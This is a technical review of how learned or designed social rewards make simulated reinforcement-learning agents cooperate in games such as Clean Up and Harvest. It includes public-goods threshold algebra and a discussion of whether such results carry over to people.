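# Does cooperation produced by learned social rewards in simulated agents carry over to people?

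## What social rewards, simulated dilemmas and transfer mean

Computer scientists have recently joined economists, psychologists and biologists in studying how self-interested parties come to cooperate. They put programs that learn by trial and error in a small virtual world and watch whether the programs end up sharing the work. When each program learns only from its own score, the group usually fails at tasks where a program can gain by slacking. Many groups succeed once the designer adds a social reward, a part of each program's reward that depends on how others fare, what they do or how they judge that program. Some researchers hope to learn about people from such simulations, and some hope to build programs that people can work with, but the simulations alone are not enough to support either hope.

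In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained groups of five agents in a video-game-like world called Clean Up. The agents earn points by eating apples in an orchard, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. The researchers penalized each agent whenever it had recently cleaned less than the group average, and penalized it much less whenever it had cleaned more. Agents that could also see how much each player had cleaned learned to keep the river clean. Whether this result carries over to people involves three separate questions: whether five people would also keep the river clean, whether showing people who has cleaned would make them clean more, and whether one of these agents would be useful in a group with four people. A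 yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

### The dilemma on paper

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Each of n players receives e tokens and pays some number c of them, from none to all, into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by M and shares it equally among the players, whoever paid. Player k ends up with

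u_k = e − c_k + (M/n) × (sum of all contributions)

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, and those values have become the usual ones. If nobody contributes, everybody keeps 20 tokens. If one player contributes all 20 and the other three contribute nothing, the pool grows to 32 and each player gets 8 from it. The contributor finishes with 8, a loss of 12, while the others finish with 28 each. If all four contribute everything, the pool grows from 80 to 128 and each player finishes with 32, a gain of 12.

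The fraction M/n is the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), the amount a contributor gets back from each token contributed. Here it is 0.4, so each token contributed costs its owner a net 0.6, whatever the others do. Even if everyone else contributes everything, a player who contributes nothing ends with 44 tokens instead of 32. The dilemma exists as long as M lies between 1 and n. If M is below 1, contributing lowers the group's total. If M is above n, contributors get back more than they put in, so even a selfish player would contribute.

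Games in which players don't simply choose how much to contribute need a looser definition of a social dilemma. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) sort ways of playing into cooperative and defecting ones and compare their average payoffs. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than either mutual defection or cooperating while others defect. There must also be a temptation to defect, which can take the form of fear, greed or, as in the public goods game, both. Fear means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

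### Agents and their rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward over time. Later rewards are discounted. In the 2025 Clean Up work the discount was 1% per step, so an apple 100 steps away counted for about 37% as much as an apple now. Discounting matters in a dilemma like Clean Up because the rewards from cleaning the river come late and go mostly to other players.

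In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such learners share one environment, each learning to increase its own reward. Formally, this is a Markov game, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state given everyone's actions, and a separate reward for each player. Usually each player sees only part of the state. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, stress a difficulty that a lone learner does not have: each agent's environment includes the other players, who keep changing as they learn.

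A social reward enters by simple addition:

total reward = environment reward + social reward

Papers also call the added part an intrinsic reward, an intrinsic motivation or a social preference. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes three common forms. A benevolent term adds a multiple of the other agents' average outcome. Social value orientation mixes the agent's own outcome with others' outcomes in a ratio set by an angle, where 0 degrees counts only the agent's own outcome and 45 degrees counts both equally. Inequity aversion, from an economic model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, subtracts one penalty when the agent is behind others and another when it is ahead.

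All three forms normally require the agent to read the other agents' rewards. A simulator can supply these, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that people do not see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. The penalty in the opening case needs only a record of how much each player cleaned, which an experimenter can show on a screen.

### Clean Up and Harvest

Much of this research uses two games, each representing a different kind of dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, a person must give something up to provide something everyone shares, while a commons dilemma requires people to hold back from using up a shared resource.

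Clean Up is the public goods dilemma. In the 2018 version by Hughes and colleagues, five players move around a grid and see only the area near them. Each apple is worth one point. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and past a threshold they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that threshold with no apples, so nobody can earn points until somebody cleans the river. Cleaning works only at short range, so the cleaner has to leave the apples to the others. Players can also penalize one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. For the agents in the 2025 study, the chance of apple growth per step fell linearly from 0.03 with a clean river to zero with 32% of the river polluted.

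Harvest models a commons as a shared orchard that the players can exhaust. Whether an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain close by. In the 2018 version, the chance per step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. On average, a spot in a dense patch refills in 20 steps and a spot with a single neighbour takes 200, while a stripped patch stays bare for the rest of the episode. A player alone in the orchard would have no reason to take the last apple of a patch. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of such games, explains that when several players share the orchard, each has a reason to take that apple because someone else may otherwise do so.

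Players in both games cooperate through a sequence of actions, which in Clean Up includes walking, turning and aiming. In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the usual laboratory games, in which a player makes one choice and a table gives the payoff. A group in Clean Up might take turns at the river or divide it into territories, so researchers can compare people and agents on when and where they contribute as well as on how much.

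Because these games are so rich, nobody can work out the payoffs from the rules alone. To check that the games were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues had to train both cooperators and defectors. In Clean Up, they took the cleaning tool away from some agents and gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean, then plotted what each type earned for each number of cooperators. The rules also vary between studies, so a result in Clean Up describes one version of the game. The *Melting Pot 2.0* version has seven players, and its beam removes a player for 50 steps instead of imposing a fine. In its version of Harvest, a spot with one neighbour takes 1,000 steps to refill on average.

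### Four things that "learned" can mean

Often the agents learn only their behaviour, while a designer writes the social reward and fixes its weights. In 2018, for example, Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights for inequity aversion and got their strongest results with 5 for being behind other agents and 0.05 for being ahead. A designer also chose the penalty for cleaning too little in the opening case. Such experiments can show what follows if agents have a certain motive, but not where the motive comes from.

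The weights can also evolve. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) computed the social reward with a tiny neural network that takes in every player's recent or expected rewards. Agents learned quickly under a given network, while the networks changed slowly through selection and small random changes. Whether altruism evolves in such a system depends on how fitness is measured. According to evolutionary theory, it will not evolve if agents meet at random and each network is selected on its own bearer's score. So in one design, Wang and colleagues gave all five players the same reward network and selected it on the group's total score. The designer then no longer sets the weights, but still chooses a selection rule that favours groups.

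Agents can also learn to reward each other. In the method of Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, each agent has an incentive function that pays the other players according to what they do:

total reward of agent j = environment reward of j + sum of the rewards the other agents give to j

The giver is penalized for the rewards it hands out, and it tunes the function that sets them to raise its own reward from the environment. In Yang and colleagues' two-player Escape Room game, one player must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. If the second player gave the first 2 points for pulling the lever, both would be better off. Agents struggle to learn this exchange by ordinary trial and error, because the reward changes the recipient's habits only after many episodes, long after it was given. Yang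 and colleagues address this by having the giver estimate how its reward will change what the recipient learns. The resulting incentive looks more like a wage than concern for others.

Finally, an agent can internalise a reward that began as someone else's approval. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) had a simulated caregiver reward a learner for reaching a green square, then removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square. Another learner had trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's approval, and it kept going to the square because the model now supplied the reward. In a helping task, the caregiver approved only when a second player reached its goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. The learner with an internal model kept helping after the caregiver was removed. With one-twelfth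 of the training data, however, the internal model was so inaccurate that the agent walked in loops, collecting internal reward and reaching the square less often.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built something close to this for whole groups. Their agents see who punishes whom and learn from it to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. The designers built in the agents' motivation to punish as the group does, rather than having them learn it.

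Internalised approval most closely resembles how people acquire their values, but it may not be the best predictor of what adults do in an experiment, because they arrive with their values already formed.

### Three senses of transfer

External validity means how far a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. For simulated cooperation, it helps to split this idea into parts.

Transfer as prediction means that people behave as the simulated group did. The same simulator can take human or artificial players, so researchers can use the agents' behaviour to predict people's, as Hertz and colleagues note. In the 2025 study, Hughes and colleagues judge their model by "stylized facts", regularities that any candidate model ought to reproduce. The two they use are that people cooperate in Clean Up when they can identify each other and track contributions, and that anonymity destroys this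 cooperation. Matching both facts is a modest success, since other models might match them too, as the researchers acknowledge. The evidence would be stronger if the forecast came before the human data, got the size of the change right as well as its direction, and was more accurate than a forecast from agents without the social reward.

Transfer as mechanism means that a rule found in simulation works on people. The rule might be to publish everyone's contributions, or to divide the pool in a new way. The test is to impose it on some groups of people and not on others, and to compare what they contribute and earn. A rule can fail this test even if the simulation predicts people's behaviour well. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for human participants, argues that agreement with human outputs need not mean the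 same decision process. If agents clean to escape a penalty and people clean because they expect others to return the favour, a rule that works through the penalty may not change what people do. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) goes further and treats the individual-level mechanism as the phenomenon under study in work on cooperation and sanctioning. On that view, a match between group averages is little evidence that the mechanism is the same. A rule may also help people even though the simulation got their level of cooperation wrong.

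Transfer as partner means that a trained agent cooperates well with people. Du and colleagues describe the skill as cooperating with like-minded strangers while resisting those who try to exploit it. Tests usually substitute unfamiliar programs for human strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* places trained agents among programs they did not encounter in training and scores the agents' average return. In one Clean Up test, three trained agents join four programs that always clean, and the agents do best by eating apples and staying away from the river. Human cleaners might not tolerate that for long. A test with people should therefore measure the people's return, and preferably compare it with their return when a human replaces the agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* does propose measuring the unfamiliar programs' return as a hint of likely effects on humans, but only as a secondary score.

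Success in one sense can mean failure in another. An agent whose behavior correctly predicts that of anonymous people will leave the river dirty, so nobody would choose it as a partner.

### Two families of parameter

Whether a group cooperates depends heavily on two kinds of parameter that a designer can adjust. Both go by many names, so this report uses its own working labels, which are not established terms. A "productivity term" is any parameter that sets how much benefit a unit of cooperative effort creates. A "cost-tolerance term" is any parameter that sets how much loss to itself an agent accepts for others' benefit or for a norm.

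| Where it occurs | Parameter | Working label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods game | multiplier M, or the MPCR M/n | productivity |
| Clean Up | speed of apple growth at a given level of pollution | productivity |
| Harvest | chance of regrowth for each number of neighbours | productivity |
| Benevolent reward | weight on the others' average outcome | cost tolerance |
| Social value orientation | angle between own and others' outcomes | cost tolerance |
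| Inequity aversion | weights on being behind and being ahead | cost tolerance |
| Penalty in the opening case | weights on cleaning less and more than average | cost tolerance |

Even for social rewards of the same family, comparing weights is informative only within a single study. The 2018 and 2025 Clean Up studies both use α for their main penalty on falling behind, with a value of 5 in one and about 2.7 in the other. But the 2018 weight multiplies a gap in rewards and penalizes the agent that earned less, while the 2025 weight multiplies a gap in cleaning and penalizes the agent that worked less.

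## How productivity and cost tolerance decide the outcome in theory

In the public goods game, unlike in Clean Up, simple algebra gives the exact weight an agent must place on the others' payoffs before it contributes.

### The threshold

Suppose a player cares about its own payoff and also puts a weight w on the payoff of each other member. A player with w = 0 is selfish, and a player with w = 1 values everyone's tokens as much as its own. It tries to maximize

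U_i = u_i + w × (sum of the other members' payoffs)

Now let this player move one token from its own pile into the pool. It gives up the token and gets m back, so its own payoff changes by −(1 − m). Each of the other n − 1 members receives m. The change in U_i is

−(1 − m) + w(n − 1)m

and the player contributes when this is at least zero, which means

w ≥ (1 − m) / ((n − 1)m)

The top of the fraction is what a token costs the giver, and the bottom is what everyone else gains from it. The fraction does not depend on what the other players contribute, so whatever they do, a player above the threshold contributes everything and a player below it contributes nothing.

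In a four-player game with M = 1.6, m is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. With M = 3, m is 0.75 and the threshold falls to 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. An agent with w = 0.2 values a contributed token at −0.6 + 0.24 = −0.36 in the first game and at −0.25 + 0.45 = +0.20 in the second. It therefore free-rides in the first and contributes everything in the second, with the switch at M = 2.5. An observer who saw only one game would call the agent selfish or generous depending on the game.

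Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, derived the same boundary differently. They add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own and find the smallest α at which some outcome is both best for the group and a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its choice alone. For the public goods game, this "selfishness level" is (1 − M/n)/(M − 1), which is 1 when M = 1.6 and 0.125 when M = 3. These values differ from 0.5 and 0.11 only because the group's payoff includes the player's own, which therefore counts 1 + α times while everyone else's counts α times. The weight on others' payoffs relative to the player's own is w = α/(1 + α), which converts 1 to 0.5 and 0.125 to 0.11.

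Some dilemmas have no threshold short of complete impartiality. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, where people overuse a shared resource, the selfishness level is infinite, which corresponds to w = 1. This is because there is no upper limit on what they call the appeal factor, which is a player's gain from deviating divided by the group's loss. When a group is harvesting at exactly the best rate, a player who takes slightly more still gains, while the group loses almost nothing.

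Whether members of a larger group need to be more altruistic depends on whether M or m stays fixed as people join. If M stays fixed, each token's return is spread over more people, so the giver gets less back. If m stays fixed, new members benefit without reducing anyone else's share, as when more ships steer by the same lighthouse. The table shows the weight w that each player needs, starting from the usual four-player game.

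| Group size | Multiplier fixed at M = 1.6 | Return fixed at m = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

Apt and Schäfer read their formula as suggesting that the temptation to free ride grows with the number of players. This is true when the multiplier is fixed, but if the return is fixed instead, the temptation shrinks as players are added.

The weight w applies to each other person separately, but many designers of social rewards instead put a weight on the others' average payoff. That weight has to equal w(n − 1) to have the same effect, so its threshold is (1 − m)/m. This threshold stays at 1.5 for every group size if m is fixed at 0.4, but rises from 1.5 to 4 between four and eight players if M is fixed at 1.6. A simulation's prediction about group size therefore depends on whether the designer summed or averaged the others' payoffs. Summing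 may not describe people well, because it is far from obvious that a person cares ten times as much about ten times as many strangers.

### What a cooperating group reveals

Full contribution shows only that the pair (m, w) lies above the boundary. A group with m = 0.75 and w = 0.12 behaves the same as a group with m = 0.4 and w = 0.55, so we can't infer either number from the behaviour alone. In a laboratory public goods game, the experimenter chooses m, so one observation gives an upper or lower bound on w. Observing the same player at several values of M narrows the range. For example, a player who contributes at M = 3 but not at M = 1.6 has a w between 0.11 and 0.5.

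This is a serious problem for transfer as prediction. Suppose that simulated agents have w = 0.5 and people have w = 0.2. At M = 3 both groups contribute everything, so the simulation appears to model people very well. If the multiplier falls to 2, the agents keep contributing but the people stop. Even perfect agreement in one game is therefore weak evidence that the simulation will predict what people do when the game changes, which is usually what a model is needed for.

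The payoff formula also leaves out people's tastes. Some may like cleaning a virtual river and others may find it tedious, which changes their real cost of cooperating. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) presents a general model in which each agent has private rewards, for what it wants for itself, and an altruism level λ that multiplies the average private reward of its companions. (The paper calls the private rewards "intrinsic", a word that other researchers use for the social ones.) A negative λ means the agent wants to hurt its companions. An observer who watches a single group generally cannot separate private rewards from altruism, and cannot fully determine the private rewards even when λ is known.

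An observer can solve this problem by watching each agent in two different groups. In one group, an error in the estimated private rewards might mask a wrong estimate of λ, but the same error would not mask it in the other group, because the companions there want different things. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can recover λ exactly, and the private rewards up to a constant, provided that the two groups differ enough in how they change the consequences of the agent's actions.

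They tested this on randomly generated three-player games with a pool of four agents. On a scale where guessing has an error of 1, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 using play from all four possible groups, and 0.352 using the same amount of play from one group. Another method was nearly as accurate with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), but it was less robust in four-player games. Estimates from one group can therefore be accurate despite the ambiguity, but an observer would have trouble knowing when they weren't.

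Mistakes in inferring private rewards also matter for transfer as partner. In a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs working in pairs, Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. They measured error by comparing how well a chef did with such a partner and with one built from the true rewards. The error was 0.025 after watching all three pairs of chefs and 0.330 after watching only one. A partner meant to help can end up working against the chef if it is wrong about what the chef wants.

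The simulated agents in these tests met the model's assumptions. They knew each other's private rewards, and each had the same λ toward everybody. A person who is generous only when others are breaks the second assumption, because their λ changes with the group.

### When it matters what the others do

A conditional cooperator is a person who contributes more when others contribute more. No fixed w describes such a person. The standard economic model that can is inequity aversion, from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). If x_i is player i's money payoff, its utility is

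U_i = x_i − (α_i/(n − 1)) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − (β_i/(n − 1)) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The weight α is the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. (This α has nothing to do with Apt and Schäfer's.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 a player would burn a dollar just to shrink its lead, which they find implausible.

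Move one token into the pool again. The giver loses 1 − m and everyone else gains m, so the gap between the giver and each other member shifts by exactly one token. If the giver was ahead of everybody, closing the gaps by one token is worth β to it, and in no other position is the shift worth more. The most it can gain is therefore β − (1 − m). When

m + β < 1

this is negative, and free-riding is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Productivity and cost tolerance trade off against each other as before, this time along a straight line. In the usual game with m = 0.4, a contributor needs a β of at least 0.6. With m = 0.75 it needs 0.25.

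Unlike the altruist's threshold, this condition leaves the outcome open for the players who meet it. If the others contribute nothing, a lone contributor loses 1 − m on each token, plus α for falling behind them. If the others contribute ten tokens each, a player who meets the condition wants to match them. Four players with m + β above 1 can therefore settle on any common contribution, from zero to everything, and none of them will want to change theirs alone. The same people may cooperate fully or not at all, depending on what they expect of each other.

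A few free riders can also undo the rest. Suppose that k players have m + β below 1 and contribute nothing, while the others all contribute the same amount. A contributor who holds back one token saves 1 − m and falls less far behind the free riders, but it moves ahead of its fellow contributors. It keeps contributing as long as

k/(n − 1) < (m + β − 1)/(α + β)

The right-hand side is always below m/2. In the usual four-player game, where m = 0.4, that ceiling is 0.2, while a single free rider makes the left-hand side 0.33. One selfish player is therefore enough to end all contributions, however much the other three dislike being ahead. With m = 0.75 the ceiling rises to 0.375, and three players can keep contributing alongside one free rider if they all have α = β = 0.8, but not if α rises to 1. In this model, productivity therefore affects both who might contribute and how many free riders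 those people will tolerate.

Punishment reverses the role of α. Fehr and Schmidt add a second stage in which players see the contributions and can pay to reduce each other's payoffs. A player who hates being behind now helps the group, because it will pay to reduce a free rider's payoff, and a selfish player who foresees this contributes. One such enforcer can be enough if m + β is at least 1 and punishing is cheap. In a group of four, an enforcer with α = 4 can credibly threaten to punish if removing a token from another player costs it less than about 0.27 tokens. Zero contribution by everyone is still an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players would coordinate on full contribution because it is efficient and treats everyone alike, but this is an argument about players' expectations and does not follow from their preferences.

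Having several stable outcomes is a worse problem for transfer than the identification problem for altruists, because even a simulation with exactly the right α, β and m could settle on one while people settle on another. The same problem can arise for agents trained with inequity aversion, such as those of Hughes and colleagues, whenever their game has several stable outcomes.

### How much self-interest agents can keep

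Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, start from the other end and ask how selfish agents can remain. Before the game begins, the agents sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

reward after exchange = s × own reward + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (sum of the others' rewards)

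The self-interest level s* is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperating is still individually best, whatever the others do. It lies between 1/n, where everyone pools everything, and 1. Agents don't have to care about each other, because the contract transfers real rewards. But their incentives match those of an agent with w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), so s* is the threshold on w expressed on another scale. In a public goods game with marginal per-capita return m, the giver loses s(1 − m) from its own share for each token contributed and receives (1 − s)m from the others. These amounts are equal when s = m, so s* equals the marginal per-capita return.

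In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, a player gets 3 if its opponent cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Defecting raises the player's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 3, so cooperation becomes best once s × 1 is no more than (1 − s) × 3, which gives s* = 3/4. They also calculate s* for two milder dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the opponent cooperates, and in Stag Hunt, only if the opponent defects. In both games the gain is 1 and the opponent's loss is 2, so s* is 2/3.

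The Prisoner's Dilemma extends to n players if each cooperator's gift, worth c in total, is divided among all the others, and each defector gains d. Then

s* = c/(c + d(n − 1))

With c = 3 and d = 1, s* falls from 3/4 with two players to 3/5 with three and 1/3 with seven. Willis and colleagues read a falling s* as a sign that cooperation is getting harder. That reading is fair for a contract, since each agent must give up a larger share of its reward. But converting s* to w gives d/c, which is 1/3 for every group size, so an agent that cares about each companion one third as much as about itself would cooperate in all of these groups. This makes comparisons of s* between groups of different sizes easy to misread.

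Equal sharing can also make players give away more of their reward than cooperation requires. If each of three players can help only the next one round a circle, s* is still 3/5, but each could keep 3/4 by sharing only with the player who helps it. Willis and colleagues find the best arrangement with a linear program, a standard optimization method, which checks every combination of choices. Solving time roughly triples with each added player, from 0.02 seconds with eight players to 86 seconds with 17. Just listing the payoffs for 30 players takes around 30 billion numbers.

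Clean Up has too many possible courses of play for such a table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate s* by training agents in three games from the Melting Pot collection. They first train one agent alone, then add others one at a time until the game is full, with each agent learning from its own reward. This usually produces a selfish group. They then lower s in steps, training for another 9,000 episodes at each step, and look for the point at which the group recovers. They repeat the whole procedure with five random starts. Their estimate is the largest s at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured.

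| Environment | Agents | Estimated s* | Equivalent weight w on each other agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | at least 0.29, below 0.33 | above 0.33, at most 0.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 | at least 0.25, below 0.29 | above 0.4, at most 0.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none found | not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues' version of the orchard game, the average total reward rose abruptly from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. Clean Up improved more gradually, from 3,646 to 4,173 to 4,613 as s fell from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.25. The difference between the last two had a p-value of 0.06, below their cutoff of 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, Clean Up would have been in the same range as Commons Harvest, so the result is weak evidence that Clean Up is the harder dilemma.

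The estimates also depend on the learners and their starting point. The seven agents in Commons Harvest that count as cooperative collect less in total than one trained agent alone in the orchard, because they coordinate badly. "Cooperation" here means doing as well as these learners do when they share everything, which may be well below the best possible result. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned the game alone, groups also reached cooperation at an s slightly above s*, though more slowly. So s* is closer to the amount of sharing that reliably gets a selfish group to cooperate, and a group that hasn't learned to be selfish may need less.

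In Externality Mushrooms, poor learning can easily be mistaken for selfishness. Red mushrooms give 1 point to whoever eats them, and green ones give 2 points shared among all five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later profits when its companions eat the new ones. Eating green is therefore in each agent's own interest, although the immediate rewards look like a textbook dilemma. Agents trained without the gradual build-up ate almost only red mushrooms, and sharing rewards did not help, because they had failed to discover a benefit that arrived many steps later. Low cooperation in a simulation may thus reflect low productivity, low cost tolerance, or a failure to learn which actions benefit the agent.

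*SocialJax* (2025), a later suite of test games, includes reward exchange among its standard methods. It expresses the amount of sharing directly as w, the value an agent puts on a co-player's reward relative to its own, and trains agents at w = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. This scale makes results easier to compare between groups of different sizes.

### More cooperation, less welfare

This report has so far treated cooperation as the goal. That is reasonable while cooperating always raises the group's total payoff, but doubtful once people give up some of their own payoff to make each other cooperate. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares two ways of getting others to cooperate in a mathematical model of evolution. A population of 50 plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which any two members may meet. Two cooperators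 get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

Each member either always cooperates, always defects, or cooperates and then uses an incentive. In one version, incentive users give up 1 unit of payoff to punish a defecting partner, and in the other they give up 1 unit to reward a cooperating partner. At each step, a randomly chosen member has a 1% chance of switching to another strategy at random. Otherwise, it considers copying another member and is more likely to do so if that member earned more.

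Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, especially when each unit spent had a large effect. Reward usually produced higher welfare, which Han and colleagues define as the population's total payoff after subtracting the cost of the incentives. As the effect of each unit spent grew, welfare generally rose under reward and usually fell under punishment.

Much of reward's advantage over punishment comes from the assumption that a reward is worth more to the recipient than the giver gives up. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to raise or lower its partner's payoff by 3. Two rewarders who meet each earn 1 from cooperating, give up 1 and receive 3, so each finishes with 3 instead of 1. When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher finishes with −2 and the defector with −1, a total of −3 instead of the +1 they would have had without punishment. Under this assumption, rewarding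 is a second productive activity on top of the original game. Praise or help might work like this, but a cash transfer would not.

In the model, when success has very little influence on copying, the three strategies become about equally common, and cooperation is near two thirds only because two of the three strategies cooperate. Cooperation stays very low when success has a strong influence, even with an incentive worth five times its cost. The model leaves out reputation, repeated meetings and people who punish cooperators.

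Han and colleagues find a similar gap when an outside institution pays for the incentives. Reward and punishment of equal efficiency produce the same amount of cooperation, but reward gives positive welfare over a much wider range of conditions. A moderate incentive is often best. In one case, where the institution spends more on a reward than the recipient gains, welfare peaks when about half the population cooperates. With punishment that removes three units for each one spent, it peaks when about 80% cooperate.

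The same accounting applies to the games in which researchers train agents. In the 2018 version of Clean Up, each hit with the fining beam reduces the group's total by 51 points. A group that uses fines to keep its river clean can therefore finish with fewer points than a group that cleans less and fines nobody.

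## Simulations in which agents are given or learn social rewards

The algebra of the public goods game assumes that players know the rules, so productivity and cost tolerance determine their choices. A learning agent in Clean Up also has to discover by trial and error that cleaning the river makes apples grow. A social reward can therefore help the agent in two ways. It can make apples for the others rewarding, and it can help the agent learn sooner which of its actions lead to apples. People who have read the instructions already know what cleaning does, so if a social reward works mainly by speeding up this learning, the same motive may help them much less.

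### Rewards that a designer fixes

Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion compares payoffs once, after everyone has chosen. Apples in Clean Up arrive one at a time, so a comparison at a single step would mostly register who ate last. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues got around this by comparing running totals that fade over time:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here r_j(t) is player j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ makes old rewards fade faster. Each agent sees every player's total. At every step, the two inequity penalties, calculated from these totals, reduce its reward, with weight α for being behind and β for being ahead.

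The best weights in their search were α = 5 and β = 0.05. Although β, the weight on the dislike of being ahead, is small, its effect adds up because an agent is penalized at every step until its lead fades. Wang and colleagues, who used the same kind of total, let it fade by 2.5% per step. At that rate, an agent that gets one apple ahead of everyone loses 40 × β in all, or 2 points before discounting, which is twice what the apple is worth. Fehr and Schmidt thought even a β of 1 implausible for people in a one-shot game. The weights in these simulations are on a different scale from weights estimated in the laboratory, so comparing them directly would be a mistake.

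Which penalty helped depended on the game. In Clean Up, selfish agents failed. In groups of five agents that disliked being ahead, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large return. Disliking being behind did not help. In Harvest, disliking being ahead helped a little and disliking being behind helped much more, even when only one agent in five disliked being behind. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, though the group lost a great deal of its harvest to fines.

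Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly each penalty indicates the right action. An agent that is ahead in Clean Up can shrink its lead fastest by cleaning, because the others then get more apples. In Harvest, agents need to leave certain apples alone, and those apples change constantly, so a fine at the moment of overeating is a clearer signal. When the researchers delayed the social reward, its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the reward works partly by indicating which action to take, and it gives reason to doubt that people with the same dislike of inequality would improve as much as the agents did.

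The researchers also tried the rewards in three small two-player games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed a button that gave away their own apples, which selfish agents never did. Most people in dictator games also give something, usually between 10% and 50% of the sum. The reward therefore reproduces the direction of a human result outside Clean Up, which counts in its favour, but many other motives would also produce giving. Free riders could exploit the Clean Up agents, so cooperation needed a group in which nearly everyone had the motive.

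The other standard fixed reward, social value orientation, comes in two versions. In the weighted mix of outcomes described earlier, extra apples for anybody can raise the reward. The other, which Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use in their experiments, sets a target for how the group divides its rewards:

θ_i = arctan(average of the others' running totals / own running total)

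total reward = environment reward − w × |target angle − θ_i|

An agent with a target of 45 degrees is not penalized when everyone earns the same, even if everyone earns almost nothing. In the 2020 experiments that brought this reward into multi-agent learning, populations of such agents earned close to nothing in Clean Up. Populations of agents with a target of 90 degrees, who prefer the others to have everything, earned far more in total, but a few agents ended up with most of it. Populations with mixed targets had a higher median return. The experimenters chose w separately for each game, using 0.1 for Clean Up and 0.2 for a version of Harvest.

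### Evolved rewards, payments and internalised approval

Wang and colleagues' evolved reward network takes a list f of every player's recent rewards and computes

social reward = v₁ × max(0, W₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, W₂·f + b₂)

where v, W and b evolve. A population of 50 agents supplied groups of five. Without a social reward, these groups ended with a total of about 0 in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets there by eating as fast as it can.

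Giving each agent its own reward network, selected on that agent's score, made no difference in Clean Up when groups formed at random. Reward networks did help in two other experiments. In one, all five players shared a network that evolved according to the group's total score, and they did about as well as agents with hand-tuned inequity aversion. In the other, each agent kept its own network, but the program grouped agents by how much they had recently cleaned, so that cleaners played with cleaners. These groups also scored very highly, while the same grouping without social reward achieved nothing. Altruism therefore evolved when a network did better if its agent's companions did well, either because selection counted the whole group's score or because altruists mostly met each other.

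Evolution also produced different rewards for the two games. In Clean Up, one of the two output weights shrank to almost zero, leaving a network that treats other players' rewards as good. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a way of checking that others do not take too many apples. A researcher comparing evolved altruism with human altruism would have to choose which game's version to use.

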